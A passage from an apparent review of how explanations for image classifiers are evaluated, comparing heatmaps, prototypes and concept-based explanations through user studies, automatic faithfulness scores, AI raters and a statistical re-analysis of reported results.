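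Eleven machine-learning researchers took a version of the ImageNet test. Those who saw similar pictures scored 76.7%, and those who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. With six people in one group and five in the other, this is only weak support for the main result.

Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may be errors in the dataset's labels. Nguyen and colleagues examined medium-difficulty ImageNet pictures that people misjudged when shown similar pictures, and found that about 63% had debatable labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the rate at which people appeared to accept the AI's errors fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the analysis left out 23 ambiguous medical images from a set of 50.

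### When heatmaps have helped

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared people with and without a heatmap. Of these 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The figures overlap because one study can report different results for different conditions or measures. Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from them, since a study was counted as finding a benefit even if it found one in only a single condition. The review also set no minimum quality standard, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

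Heatmaps helped most often when people had to judge the classifier, for example whether it relied on a misleading background. In these tasks, they were usually more helpful when the classifier was wrong. They rarely helped people decide what a picture showed, however difficult the picture was, and then only when the classifier was right. In one medical study, heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to find disease in healthy patients.

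Teaching was an exception. Novices did better on a later test when heatmaps had shown them where to look as they learned to tell similar categories apart.

Müller argues that a heatmap helps when a person needs to know where the classifier found its evidence, because a heatmap shows only the location. This would explain why Grad-CAM helped Colin and colleagues' participants with the husky classifier, but no heatmap helped with the classifier that confused two species of fox. The two species have their distinguishing features in the same places, so the maps look alike. Bird predictions are hard to judge for the same reason, since a map that marks the head doesn't show whether the head belongs to the right species.

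If this is correct, adding information about *what* the classifier found should help. In every study that combined heatmaps with concepts or example pictures, the combination worked better than heatmaps alone. Participants in HIVE likewise did better when they also saw photographs of the predicted class.

Müller is wary of HIVE's positive results for Grad-CAM because HIVE compared them with guessing, perhaps the weakest baseline. But Müller's review also cites HIVE as evidence that heatmaps make people more likely to agree with a model's predictions. Showing such an increase requires a comparison group that saw no heatmaps.

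### Newer experiments

Several later teams used similar tasks, often without adding the missing group. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to extract prototypes from an existing network without retraining it. They asked 60 people per dataset a version of HIVE's agreement question. On ImageNet, participants accepted 63.7% of correct predictions and 55.3% of incorrect ones. On birds, they accepted 61.1% of correct predictions and 70.6% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.26.

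Borycki and colleagues describe this as significant confidence in correct predictions, combined with the difficulty in spotting errors that earlier studies had found. But the 61.1% figure doesn't support the method if people accept wrong predictions even more often. The team also excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question. This sensibly removes careless participants, but it also removes people who said yes to everything, so the tendency to say yes may be stronger than the figures show.

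In a second experiment, participants saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and picked the class they thought the model had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, slightly but significantly better than guessing. *ProDG* (2026) reports a similar two-option test in which people clearly beat chance on ImageNet and did less well on birds. One of the two explanations came from a randomly chosen class, which makes the test easier than real use, where the model is most likely to confuse closely related species.

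In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) compared two ways of choosing example pictures. Their 98 participants judged a classifier's answers for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the answers in the test were wrong. One group saw the three training examples most similar to the digit, and the other saw three chosen to be typical of the predicted class.

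The typical examples worked better. Participants who saw them judged 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. On a five-point scale of how correct an answer seemed, they rated the classifier's mistakes lower than the other group did (an average of 2.49, compared with 2.83) but its correct answers almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). They were therefore better at spotting errors, not just more suspicious of every answer. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the explanations.

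This result suggests that showing people typical examples of the predicted class could remedy the problem with dogs, because such examples make it easier to see that a misclassified image doesn't match. Training examples chosen for their resemblance to the image tend to hide the mistake. Ford and Keane had no group without explanations, so they could show that one set of examples was better than the other, but not how much either helped.

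A study can include the missing comparison without recruiting another group by revealing the information in stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. They could revise their own answers along the way. Their accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

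Here people became more confident after seeing an explanation without becoming more accurate, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues suspected. But the sample is small, and the explanation always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from spending longer on the puzzle. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses a similar sequence for models that answer questions about pictures, and asks people at each stage whether they believe the answer. In HIVE's bird task, asking this before showing the heatmap would have shown how many people already believed the model.

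## Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

A program can compute a deletion score for thousands of heatmaps overnight, while an experiment with people takes weeks to prepare. If heatmaps with better scores also helped people more, researchers could use the scores to choose methods and save experiments for a final check. Colin and colleagues tested this by measuring how much six heatmap methods helped people and checking whether automatic scores predicted the results.

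### Learning to predict a classifier

The study's 1,150 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were asked to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw one during the test. Participants could look back at the five study images, so the test didn't depend much on memory.

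Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people: one for each of the six methods, one with no explanation, and one with the control heatmap. The three scenarios used the husky classifier that relied on the background, the leaf classifier, and a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As with the huskies, half the classifier's answers about the foxes were wrong, so someone who simply named the right animal would score 50%.

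The team excluded anyone who failed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions, or a question that repeated a study image whose answer was still available. The results therefore describe the 723 fairly attentive people who remained.

The measure of usefulness is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)),

where f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them. In words, it is accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

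People who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the husky classifier's answers in the three sessions, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people who had seen no explanation. The ratios between the two groups are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average, about 1.34, is the overall score. The table shows this score for every method, with an asterisk marking a significant improvement over no explanation.

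| Heatmap | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain derivative | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how much the class score falls at each position.

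No method helped with the foxes, and the best method for the huskies was not the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that which method works best depends on the size of the features a classifier uses. Snow fills a large area, which the plain derivative breaks up into specks. Leaf veins are thin, and Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to single them out.

This is plausible, but the change in ranking is smaller than the asterisks make it look. Grad-CAM clearly beat the plain derivative on the huskies, but on the leaves five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13. With 30 people per group, differences that small could easily be chance. The paper calls SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one that helped significantly in two scenarios, but Grad-CAM had a higher average across those two.

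Scores from different scenarios are also hard to compare because their maximums differ. People who saw no explanation already predicted about 75% of the leaf classifier's answers, so perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33. The maximum for the huskies was about 1.63.

### Why the heatmaps failed with the foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why heatmaps did not help with the fox images. One was that these heatmaps were less faithful to the classifier, but their deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, did not differ notably from those in the other scenarios. In the two scenarios where heatmaps did help, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The team also tried the insertion score and μFidelity, which checks whether removing a set of pixels lowers the class score in proportion to their stated importance, but neither predicted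 usefulness any better.

Another possibility was that the heatmaps were too complicated to read. The team roughly measured complexity by how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG, since simpler pictures take up less space. For the huskies, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. But the leaf results were inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why the fox heatmaps failed.

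The third possibility was that the highlighted regions looked too similar in the two classes, so knowing where to look helped people little. The team cut out the regions each method marked as most important and compared them across classes using LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The husky regions scored between 0.24 and 0.31 and the fox regions between 0.38 and 0.41 on the team's scale, where higher means more alike. Across all methods and scenarios, greater similarity went with lower usefulness.

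This is the best-supported of the three explanations. On the huskies, similarity puts the six methods in order of usefulness, apart from a tie for last place. The team also suggests that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but its own figures include an exception. The leaf regions marked by Integrated Gradients scored 0.411, slightly higher than any of the fox regions, yet the method significantly helped people with the leaves.

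The husky result has another possible explanation. That classifier relied on the background, and snow looks very different from grass. A method that correctly marked the background would therefore get a lower similarity score than one that wrongly marked the animals. On the huskies, the measure may partly reflect faithfulness, although it was meant as an alternative to faithfulness.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, addresses what heatmaps leave out. It describes CRAFT, a method that extracts the concepts a classifier uses and estimates the importance of each. The thesis also considers changing the classifier itself. Training networks to imitate human explanations made their strategies more human-like and improved their accuracy.

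### How much the missing correlation proves

Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores are poor predictors of usefulness, and that focusing too heavily on them may produce less useful explanations. Their data support the first claim for the scores they tested, but the second is much less certain.

The main problem is that the study tested only six methods per scenario. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The fox scenario provides no evidence about the scores because no method helped there. The leaf scenario provides little because nearly all the methods were about equally useful, leaving little difference for a score to predict. The case against faithfulness scores therefore rests largely on how six methods performed with one biased classifier.

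Given the deletion score's known biases, it may also have failed to predict usefulness because it measures faithfulness badly.

The control heatmap contained no information about the classifier and was the least useful for both the huskies and the leaves, which suggests that faithfulness matters. Perhaps a heatmap has to be somewhat faithful to help anyone, but beyond that point, further gains in faithfulness matter less than whether people can read it. Testing this would require methods across the whole range from uninformative to highly faithful, but the six in this study were all established methods.

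The participants were lay people who had to choose between two classes after studying at most 15 images. An engineer who spends a week with a classifier might find a faithful but complicated heatmap more useful than they did.

### Other comparisons of scores and people

Kim and colleagues tested whether localisation scores for individual Grad-CAM heatmaps were related to people's responses to them. They calculated three scores: the pointing game, a version of it that measures how much of the heatmap's total brightness falls on the object, and the overlap between the highlighted area and the object. In the agreement task, these scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction. The team also found no meaningful relationship between the scores and participants' choices in the distinction task.

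These results show that localisation scores don't predict which Grad-CAM heatmaps people will find convincing. They don't replicate the finding about faithfulness, because localisation scores don't measure faithfulness and confidence isn't the same as usefulness.

In a later experiment, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) assigned 166 people to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME, which estimates the importance of image regions by hiding some of them and fitting a simple model to the results. Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are random, had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM improved people's performance the most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods.

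The problem extends beyond heatmaps. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of the quality of counterfactual explanations. The correlations were generally small and varied widely between datasets. Combining scores didn't help, and predictions of the ratings often got worse as the researchers added more scores. The ratings do not measure how well people performed with the explanations.

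*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) shows that automatic scores, people's preferences and their performance can diverge within a single paper. It introduces a method that divides a photograph into shapes and estimates how much each shape contributes to the prediction. The researchers asked 43 people to name the object in photographs masked according to each method's explanation, and separately asked them which explanation was easiest to interpret. The automatic scores in this table are averages over three networks on ImageNet.

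| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Objects named correctly | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 0.792 | 0.175 | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.685 | 0.253 | 91.7% | 15.2% |

ShapBPT is a similar method that uses a hierarchy of image regions. The three methods rank in the same order on the insertion and deletion scores as in people's preferences. The order differs for people's performance, since Grad-CAM came last on both scores but first on naming objects. Its lead of two percentage points over MorphoSHAP is too small to mean much with 976 trials spread over several methods. But MorphoSHAP's large lead on the automatic scores didn't come with a large lead in people's performance.

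The naming task is also an odd test of an explanation. People can name an object in a masked photograph without learning anything about the classifier if enough of the object is visible. If the classifier relied on the background, a faithful mask would hide the object, and people would struggle to name it.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also report that people decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, taking a median of 6.78 seconds, and interpret this as lower mental effort. But speed may not be a good substitute for accuracy. Colin and colleagues found no trend toward people working faster with more useful heatmaps.

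### Simulated users and AI raters

Müller considers user studies unavoidable if explanations are meant to support human decisions. Some researchers hope AI models can do at least part of this work, either by performing the participants' task or by grading the explanations.

A simulated user is a model that does the task in a person's place. In the fox experiment, for example, it would study the same images and heatmaps and then predict the classifier's answers. Such a model can sometimes do the task without any explanation, as in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, and it may also be able to use information that people can't. The plain derivative looks like static to a person, but a neural network might extract a great deal from it. A simulated user's success could therefore show that a heatmap contains useful information, but it would be weak evidence that a person could find it.

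Researchers can at least mark a simulated user's answers right or wrong, but an AI rater gives an opinion, so its value depends on how closely that opinion matches people's. Two papers from 2026 tested how closely they match.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four AI models classify images and explain their answers in words or formal logic. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, rated the 4,608 explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. To check these ratings, three researchers scored a sample of 192 explanations, with two scoring each one. The team also compared GPT-5-thinking-mini's ratings with those of a second AI model, Qwen, on 3,504 explanations. The table shows the rank correlations for five of the criteria.

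| Criterion | AI judge and researchers | AI judge and second AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions all the important things in the image | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Names features that distinguish the class | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Counts things correctly | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The judge's scores correlated with the researchers' at above 0.6 on six of the nine criteria, which the team considers substantial agreement. The correlation was much lower for false claims, arguably the most important criterion. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute this to most explanations scoring close to 5 on this criterion, which left little variation to rank. This is a fair explanation, but it also means the check gives little reason to trust the judge to find the few explanations that do contain false claims.

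The check has other weaknesses. The paper doesn't report how well the researchers agreed with each other, so it's hard to say how much better the judge could have done. The researchers could also see whether each classification was correct, which may have influenced their ratings.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnergyDPS, which generates realistic images to show what activates a feature inside a vision model. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models looked at the same images, four from each of three methods, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that shared element was from 1 to 4.

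| Method | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

People, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all rated EnergyDPS first by a wide margin. People and GPT-5.4 saw almost no difference between the other two methods, but Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer. A team that used only Gemini would have reported an improvement that people barely saw. It is encouraging that the AI raters agreed with people about the clear winner, but researchers are most likely to need help with close comparisons.

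Both checks compare one set of opinions with another. An AI rater that perfectly reproduced people's ratings would also reproduce their mistakes, such as preferring explanations that make them worse at catching errors. Neither team tested whether highly rated explanations helped anyone predict what a model would do or notice when it was wrong.

### Treating each score as a hypothesis

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose validating automatic scores with a method they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers choose a task and a group of users, then state what they expect a score to predict. For example, they might expect heatmaps with better deletion scores to make lay people better at detecting a biased classifier. They then test this hypothesis in an experiment. If it holds, they can use the score to compare other methods for that task.

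The experiment by Colin and colleagues shows why a hypothesis about usefulness has to specify the task. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for detecting the husky classifier's bias, but simplicity had no clear relationship to usefulness for the leaves. A researcher who had tested simplicity only on the huskies might have recommended simpler heatmaps for every task.

Validating a score first requires the human experiments it is meant to replace, but these can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 per method, so testing 20 methods at that rate would cost about $1,000. With 20 methods, a correlation would need to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.81 for six. Once validated, the score could help researchers compare hundreds of versions of a method, too many to test on people.

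One encouraging example is the score that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel validated for individual units in a network. They designed it for one task, whereas the deletion score was never meant to predict how well people would learn how a classifier behaves.

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't specify how strongly a score must correlate with people's performance. A moderate correlation might be enough to discard the worst half of a long list of methods, but not to choose between the best two. The correlation could also weaken once researchers start designing methods to get good scores, since they may find ways to raise the score without helping users. They would therefore need to repeat the experiment from time to time with new methods. They would also need to repeat it with new users, because a score validated on lay people looking at huskies might not predict how well dermatologists do when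 looking at moles.

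## Whether different kinds of explanation can be compared fairly

Someone who wants to add explanations to a bird classifier may have to choose between a heatmap, a set of prototypes and a decision tree. Most automatic scores can't compare all three. A deletion score needs a ranking of the whole picture by importance, which a heatmap provides but ten matched image patches or a path through a tree don't. Kim and colleagues therefore compared four methods by giving people the same task with each one.

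Hesse and colleagues later partly solved this problem. For their computer-drawn birds, they calculated how much importance each explanation gave to each body part, which put heatmaps and prototypes on one scale. But this conversion discards the claim that this beak looks like that one, which is what prototypes are supposed to add. Testing explanations through a task that people perform avoids this loss, provided the task really is the same for each kind of explanation.

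### How far the task was the same

In HIVE's distinction task, every participant chose one of four options. Much else differed, as the supplementary material for *HIVE* shows:

| | Grad-CAM and BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs per person | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Photographs the model had classified correctly | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| The four options, when the model was right | Its top four classes | Its top four classes | The outcomes of the tree's last two decisions |
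| Extra work | Say which class the model predicted | Rate how similar each prototype is | Rate how similar each prototype is |
| Average length of a study | 6.9 and 6.6 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

Participants shown ProtoPNet's explanations judged only four photographs each, fewer than the other participants, because the explanations took so long to read. One lucky guess therefore adds 25 percentage points to a person's score.

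ProtoTree's participants saw the path the model had taken through most of the tree, then judged whether the prototypes at the last two forks were present in the photograph. Their two answers led to one of four species, so they never compared four complete explanations. If people are equally good at both judgements and the judgements are independent, the published score of 33.8% means they got each one right about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34. It's hard to say whether this task was easier or harder than the one with Grad-CAM. Species that separate only at the end of the tree may look alike, but so may the species that an ordinary network ranks second, third and fourth.

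Kim and colleagues also hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores, weights and class totals from the prototype explanations and shuffled the prototypes, because they wanted to know what people themselves found similar. Hiding the totals also kept participants from scoring 100% just by picking the highest one, since ProtoPNet had classified every bird photograph in this test correctly.

Grad-CAM's participants still had a similar clue, because the brightest heatmap tended to belong to the model's preferred class. The 71.2% for Grad-CAM therefore comes from people who had a hint of the model's preference, which the people behind ProtoPNet's 54.5% lacked. This makes the gap poor evidence that heatmaps are better explanations than prototypes.

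The similarity ratings may have had the opposite effect. After pruning, ProtoPNet had 1,669 prototypes, or about eight per species, so a participant made roughly 33 ratings for each photograph before choosing an answer. Making these ratings may have led people to study the explanations more closely than Grad-CAM's participants, whose only extra question was which class the model had predicted, but it may also just have tired them.

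### Different models, different interfaces

Each explanation also came from a different network. Grad-CAM explained a ResNet-50, and ProtoPNet was built on the smaller ResNet-34. On ImageNet, the network Grad-CAM explained was 76.1% accurate and BagNet was 66.7% accurate. Kim and colleagues partly allowed for this by showing Grad-CAM's and BagNet's participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. But a weaker network makes some of its mistakes on easy photographs that a stronger one would get right, and people may spot those mistakes more easily. A difference between the Grad-CAM and BagNet results could therefore come from the heatmaps or from the photographs.

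A self-explaining model's explanations are hard to evaluate separately from its network because they are built into it. With EPIC, the method Borycki and colleagues use to extract prototypes from an existing network, a team could show some people prototypes and others Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same predictions by the same network.

The interface can matter as much as the explanation. Prototypes come with the training photographs they were cut from, so people who see them learn what the predicted species looks like. Kim and colleagues gave the heatmap methods something similar when they added three photographs of the predicted class to the agreement task. These are the average accuracies on birds, with right and wrong predictions counting equally:

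| Method | Explanation as designed | With three photographs added |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| BagNet | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 59.8% | not tested |

In the first version, ProtoPNet beats Grad-CAM by seven points. With three photographs added to the heatmap, the two tie, and BagNet moves from just behind ProtoPNet to four points ahead. These gaps are small for groups of 50, but a reader who saw only the first version's results would probably credit prototypes with an advantage that may come from the accompanying photographs.

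### The dispute over simplifying

Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because most of their participants knew little about machine learning and had only a few minutes. They tried to present each method "in as favorable of a way as possible". If a complete ProtoTree overwhelms all the participants, they will score near chance, and the test won't show whether comparing a bird with prototypes is a good idea.

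Colin and colleagues object that complexity is an important property of an explanation, so removing it makes the comparison unfair. A method that people can use as published has an advantage over one that researchers must first simplify, and HIVE's scores don't reflect that advantage. Colin and colleagues' own test needs no such simplification, whatever form the explanations take, because participants all finish by predicting the classifier's answers to the same new images.

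This is a better design for comparing different forms of explanation, but Colin and colleagues tried it only on heatmaps, so they never had to decide what to do with a tree that confuses people. They too simplified the task, using classifiers with only two classes, partly to spare participants mental effort. But they made the same simplification for every method, which is easier to defend than making a different one for each.

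The two teams seem to be answering different questions. An engineer deciding whether to install ProtoPNet needs a test of the explanation users would see, with its scores, weights and dozens of patches, while a researcher deciding whether prototypes are worth developing may learn more from a simplified version. It's also unclear whether HIVE's version favoured ProtoPNet. Having fewer explanations to read presumably helped people, but removing the scores took away information the model's designers meant them to have.

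### How many concepts people can handle

Researchers can also vary an explanation's complexity and measure the effect, as *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did in a study built on HIVE. A concept-based explanation adds or subtracts points for things present in a picture. In the paper's example, a bed adds 4.2 points to "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the full explanation lists 37 such concepts.

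The team recruited 125 people online, divided them into four groups and asked them all to work out which scene the model had predicted. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were in a picture, and the interface used their answers to calculate scores for four kinds of scene. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class and no concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Model's prediction identified | Median time per picture |
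|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When explanations contained more concepts, people took much longer and missed more of the concepts, but they identified the prediction about as accurately. This suggests that cutting an explanation from 32 concepts to eight would greatly affect a comparison of speed but barely affect a comparison of accuracy.

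The team chose pictures for which anyone who recognised all the concepts correctly would always arrive at the model's prediction. People still got the wrong scene more than a third of the time, so mistakes in recognising everyday objects were enough to undermine the explanation.

The comparison with example pictures is less secure. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the predicted scene from the concepts people had marked, which isn't quite the same as letting people choose the scene themselves. And if each group had about 31 people, the eight-concept group's 4.8-point lead over the example-picture group is smaller than its margin of error.

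The paper concludes that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, well below the 112 to 1,197 that existing methods use. However, no participant did the task with more than 32. The limit comes from a separate question, which showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation of each size could account for and asked which size they preferred. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Preference often differs from performance, so this result is better evidence of how many concepts people like than of how many they can use.

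Unlike heatmaps, concept-based explanations also depend on a second set of pictures in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two such sets. With the first, the concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the second, they were plaything and road. The team also used the two sets to label 123 neurons, and 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. An experiment that found heatmaps more useful than concepts might therefore have had a different result with other labelled pictures.

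### How sure the difference is

Even if we ignore these differences, HIVE's scores may not be far enough apart to rank the methods. Kim and colleagues compared groups with a two-sample t-test and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.05. They did not report the calculations below, which use only their published averages and standard deviations, plus some stated assumptions.

On birds the model had classified correctly, Grad-CAM's participants averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 33.3 points, and ProtoPNet's averaged 54.5% with a standard deviation of 30.3. With 50 people in each group,

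t = (71.2 − 54.5) / √(33.3²/50 + 30.3²/50) = 16.7 / 6.37 ≈ 2.6,

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. By itself, that would count as significant.

Four methods make six possible pairs, and the more pairs a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The difference between Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet narrowly misses this threshold. The correction is cautious, and a researcher who had planned only this comparison could fairly ignore it.

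A second problem is that the 50 people in a group saw only ten different sets of photographs, with five people assigned to each set. If one set contained easy birds, all five people who saw it would do well, so their scores are not fully independent. The usual correction divides t by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of people per set and ρ is the correlation between the scores of people who saw the same set. ρ can't be calculated from the published averages. If it is 0.1, a modest value, t falls from 2.6 to 2.2. If it is above about 0.19, the difference is no longer significant even at the ordinary threshold.

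The same calculation for all six pairs gives these values:

| Pair | Difference | t | t if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and ProtoTree | 37.4 points | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Grad-CAM and BagNet | 25.6 points | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | 20.7 points | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet | 16.7 points | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| BagNet and ProtoTree | 11.8 points | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| ProtoPNet and BagNet | 8.9 points | 1.5 | 1.3 |

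After the Bonferroni correction, a difference needs a t of about 2.7 or more to be significant. Three of the six differences easily pass this threshold, with or without the allowance for shared photographs, and the other three don't. The data therefore support the conclusion that people did better in this task with Grad-CAM than with BagNet or ProtoTree, and better with ProtoPNet than with ProtoTree, but they don't support a complete ranking of the four methods.

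The standard deviation of scores in the ProtoTree group was 15.9 points, close to the 15 or so that luck would produce over ten photographs if everyone had the same ability. In the Grad-CAM group it was 33.3 points, well above the 20 or so that luck would produce over the five relevant photographs each participant answered. Either some sets of photographs were much easier than others or some participants were much better at the task, perhaps because only some of them noticed that the brightest map was usually the right choice.

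### Heatmaps against heatmaps

Two heatmaps should be easier to compare than explanations of different kinds, because they have the same form, they can explain the same prediction by the same network, and many metrics exist for scoring them.

Explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The researchers then measured the disagreement, partly with ImageNet photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide regions of a picture to see how the model's output changes, ranked the regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings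 would give.

The contrast arises partly because it is much easier to agree on the order of a few large regions than on the order of tens of thousands of pixels. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Integrated Gradients measures how much each pixel contributed compared with a blank image, while SmoothGrad measures sensitivity to small changes. Someone who has to act on a heatmap needs to know which of these it shows, but few people seem to. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

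An automatic score could serve as a referee if it gave consistent verdicts. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing, where several raters mark the same people and a good test produces similar marks. Here, each photograph acted as a rater and ranked the heatmap methods by their scores on that photograph. The measure of agreement is

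α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every photograph gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

The team compared four heatmap methods with an edge detector on 10,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. The highest agreement for any version of any score was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, because part of the agreement came from ranking the edge detector last.

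The order of deletion mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient × input was the best method. When they removed the least important pixels first, it was the worst, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so a score that puts it near the top can't be measuring faithfulness alone. The team attributes the edge detector's high score to the low importance it gives to large areas of plain colour, since painting over them with the average colour removes little that the network uses.

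These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The average over 10,000 photographs can also be stable even when results for single photographs show low agreement. A stable average may be enough for choosing a method for a large project, but it gives little assurance to a doctor looking at one scan.

Later work has found similar conflicts. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* tested heatmaps for satellite and aerial images. Occlusion scored highest on one measure of faithfulness (0.73), while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for highest on a second measure (0.61). On a measure of stability, random maps beat every real method on two of the three sets of images. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) compared seven methods on skin images by keeping only the part of each heatmap above a brightness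 cut-off and measuring how well it overlapped with a target region. Changing the cut-off alone could reverse the ranking. Aksoy recommends averaging over all cut-offs, which removes one arbitrary choice but still assumes that the network should be using the target region.

### Pooling the scores

If no single score can be trusted, researchers might combine several. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 heatmap methods on photographs and two kinds of three-dimensional data, using 20 scores, 11 of which measure faithfulness. Across all networks and datasets, the study examined 7,560 combinations.

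For each method, they checked whether the scores agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. The scores agreed this closely in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and for Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting images. For four other methods, including Occlusion and gradient × input, the scores did so in only about 27% of cases. A team that tested Occlusion with one or two scores could therefore honestly report almost any result.

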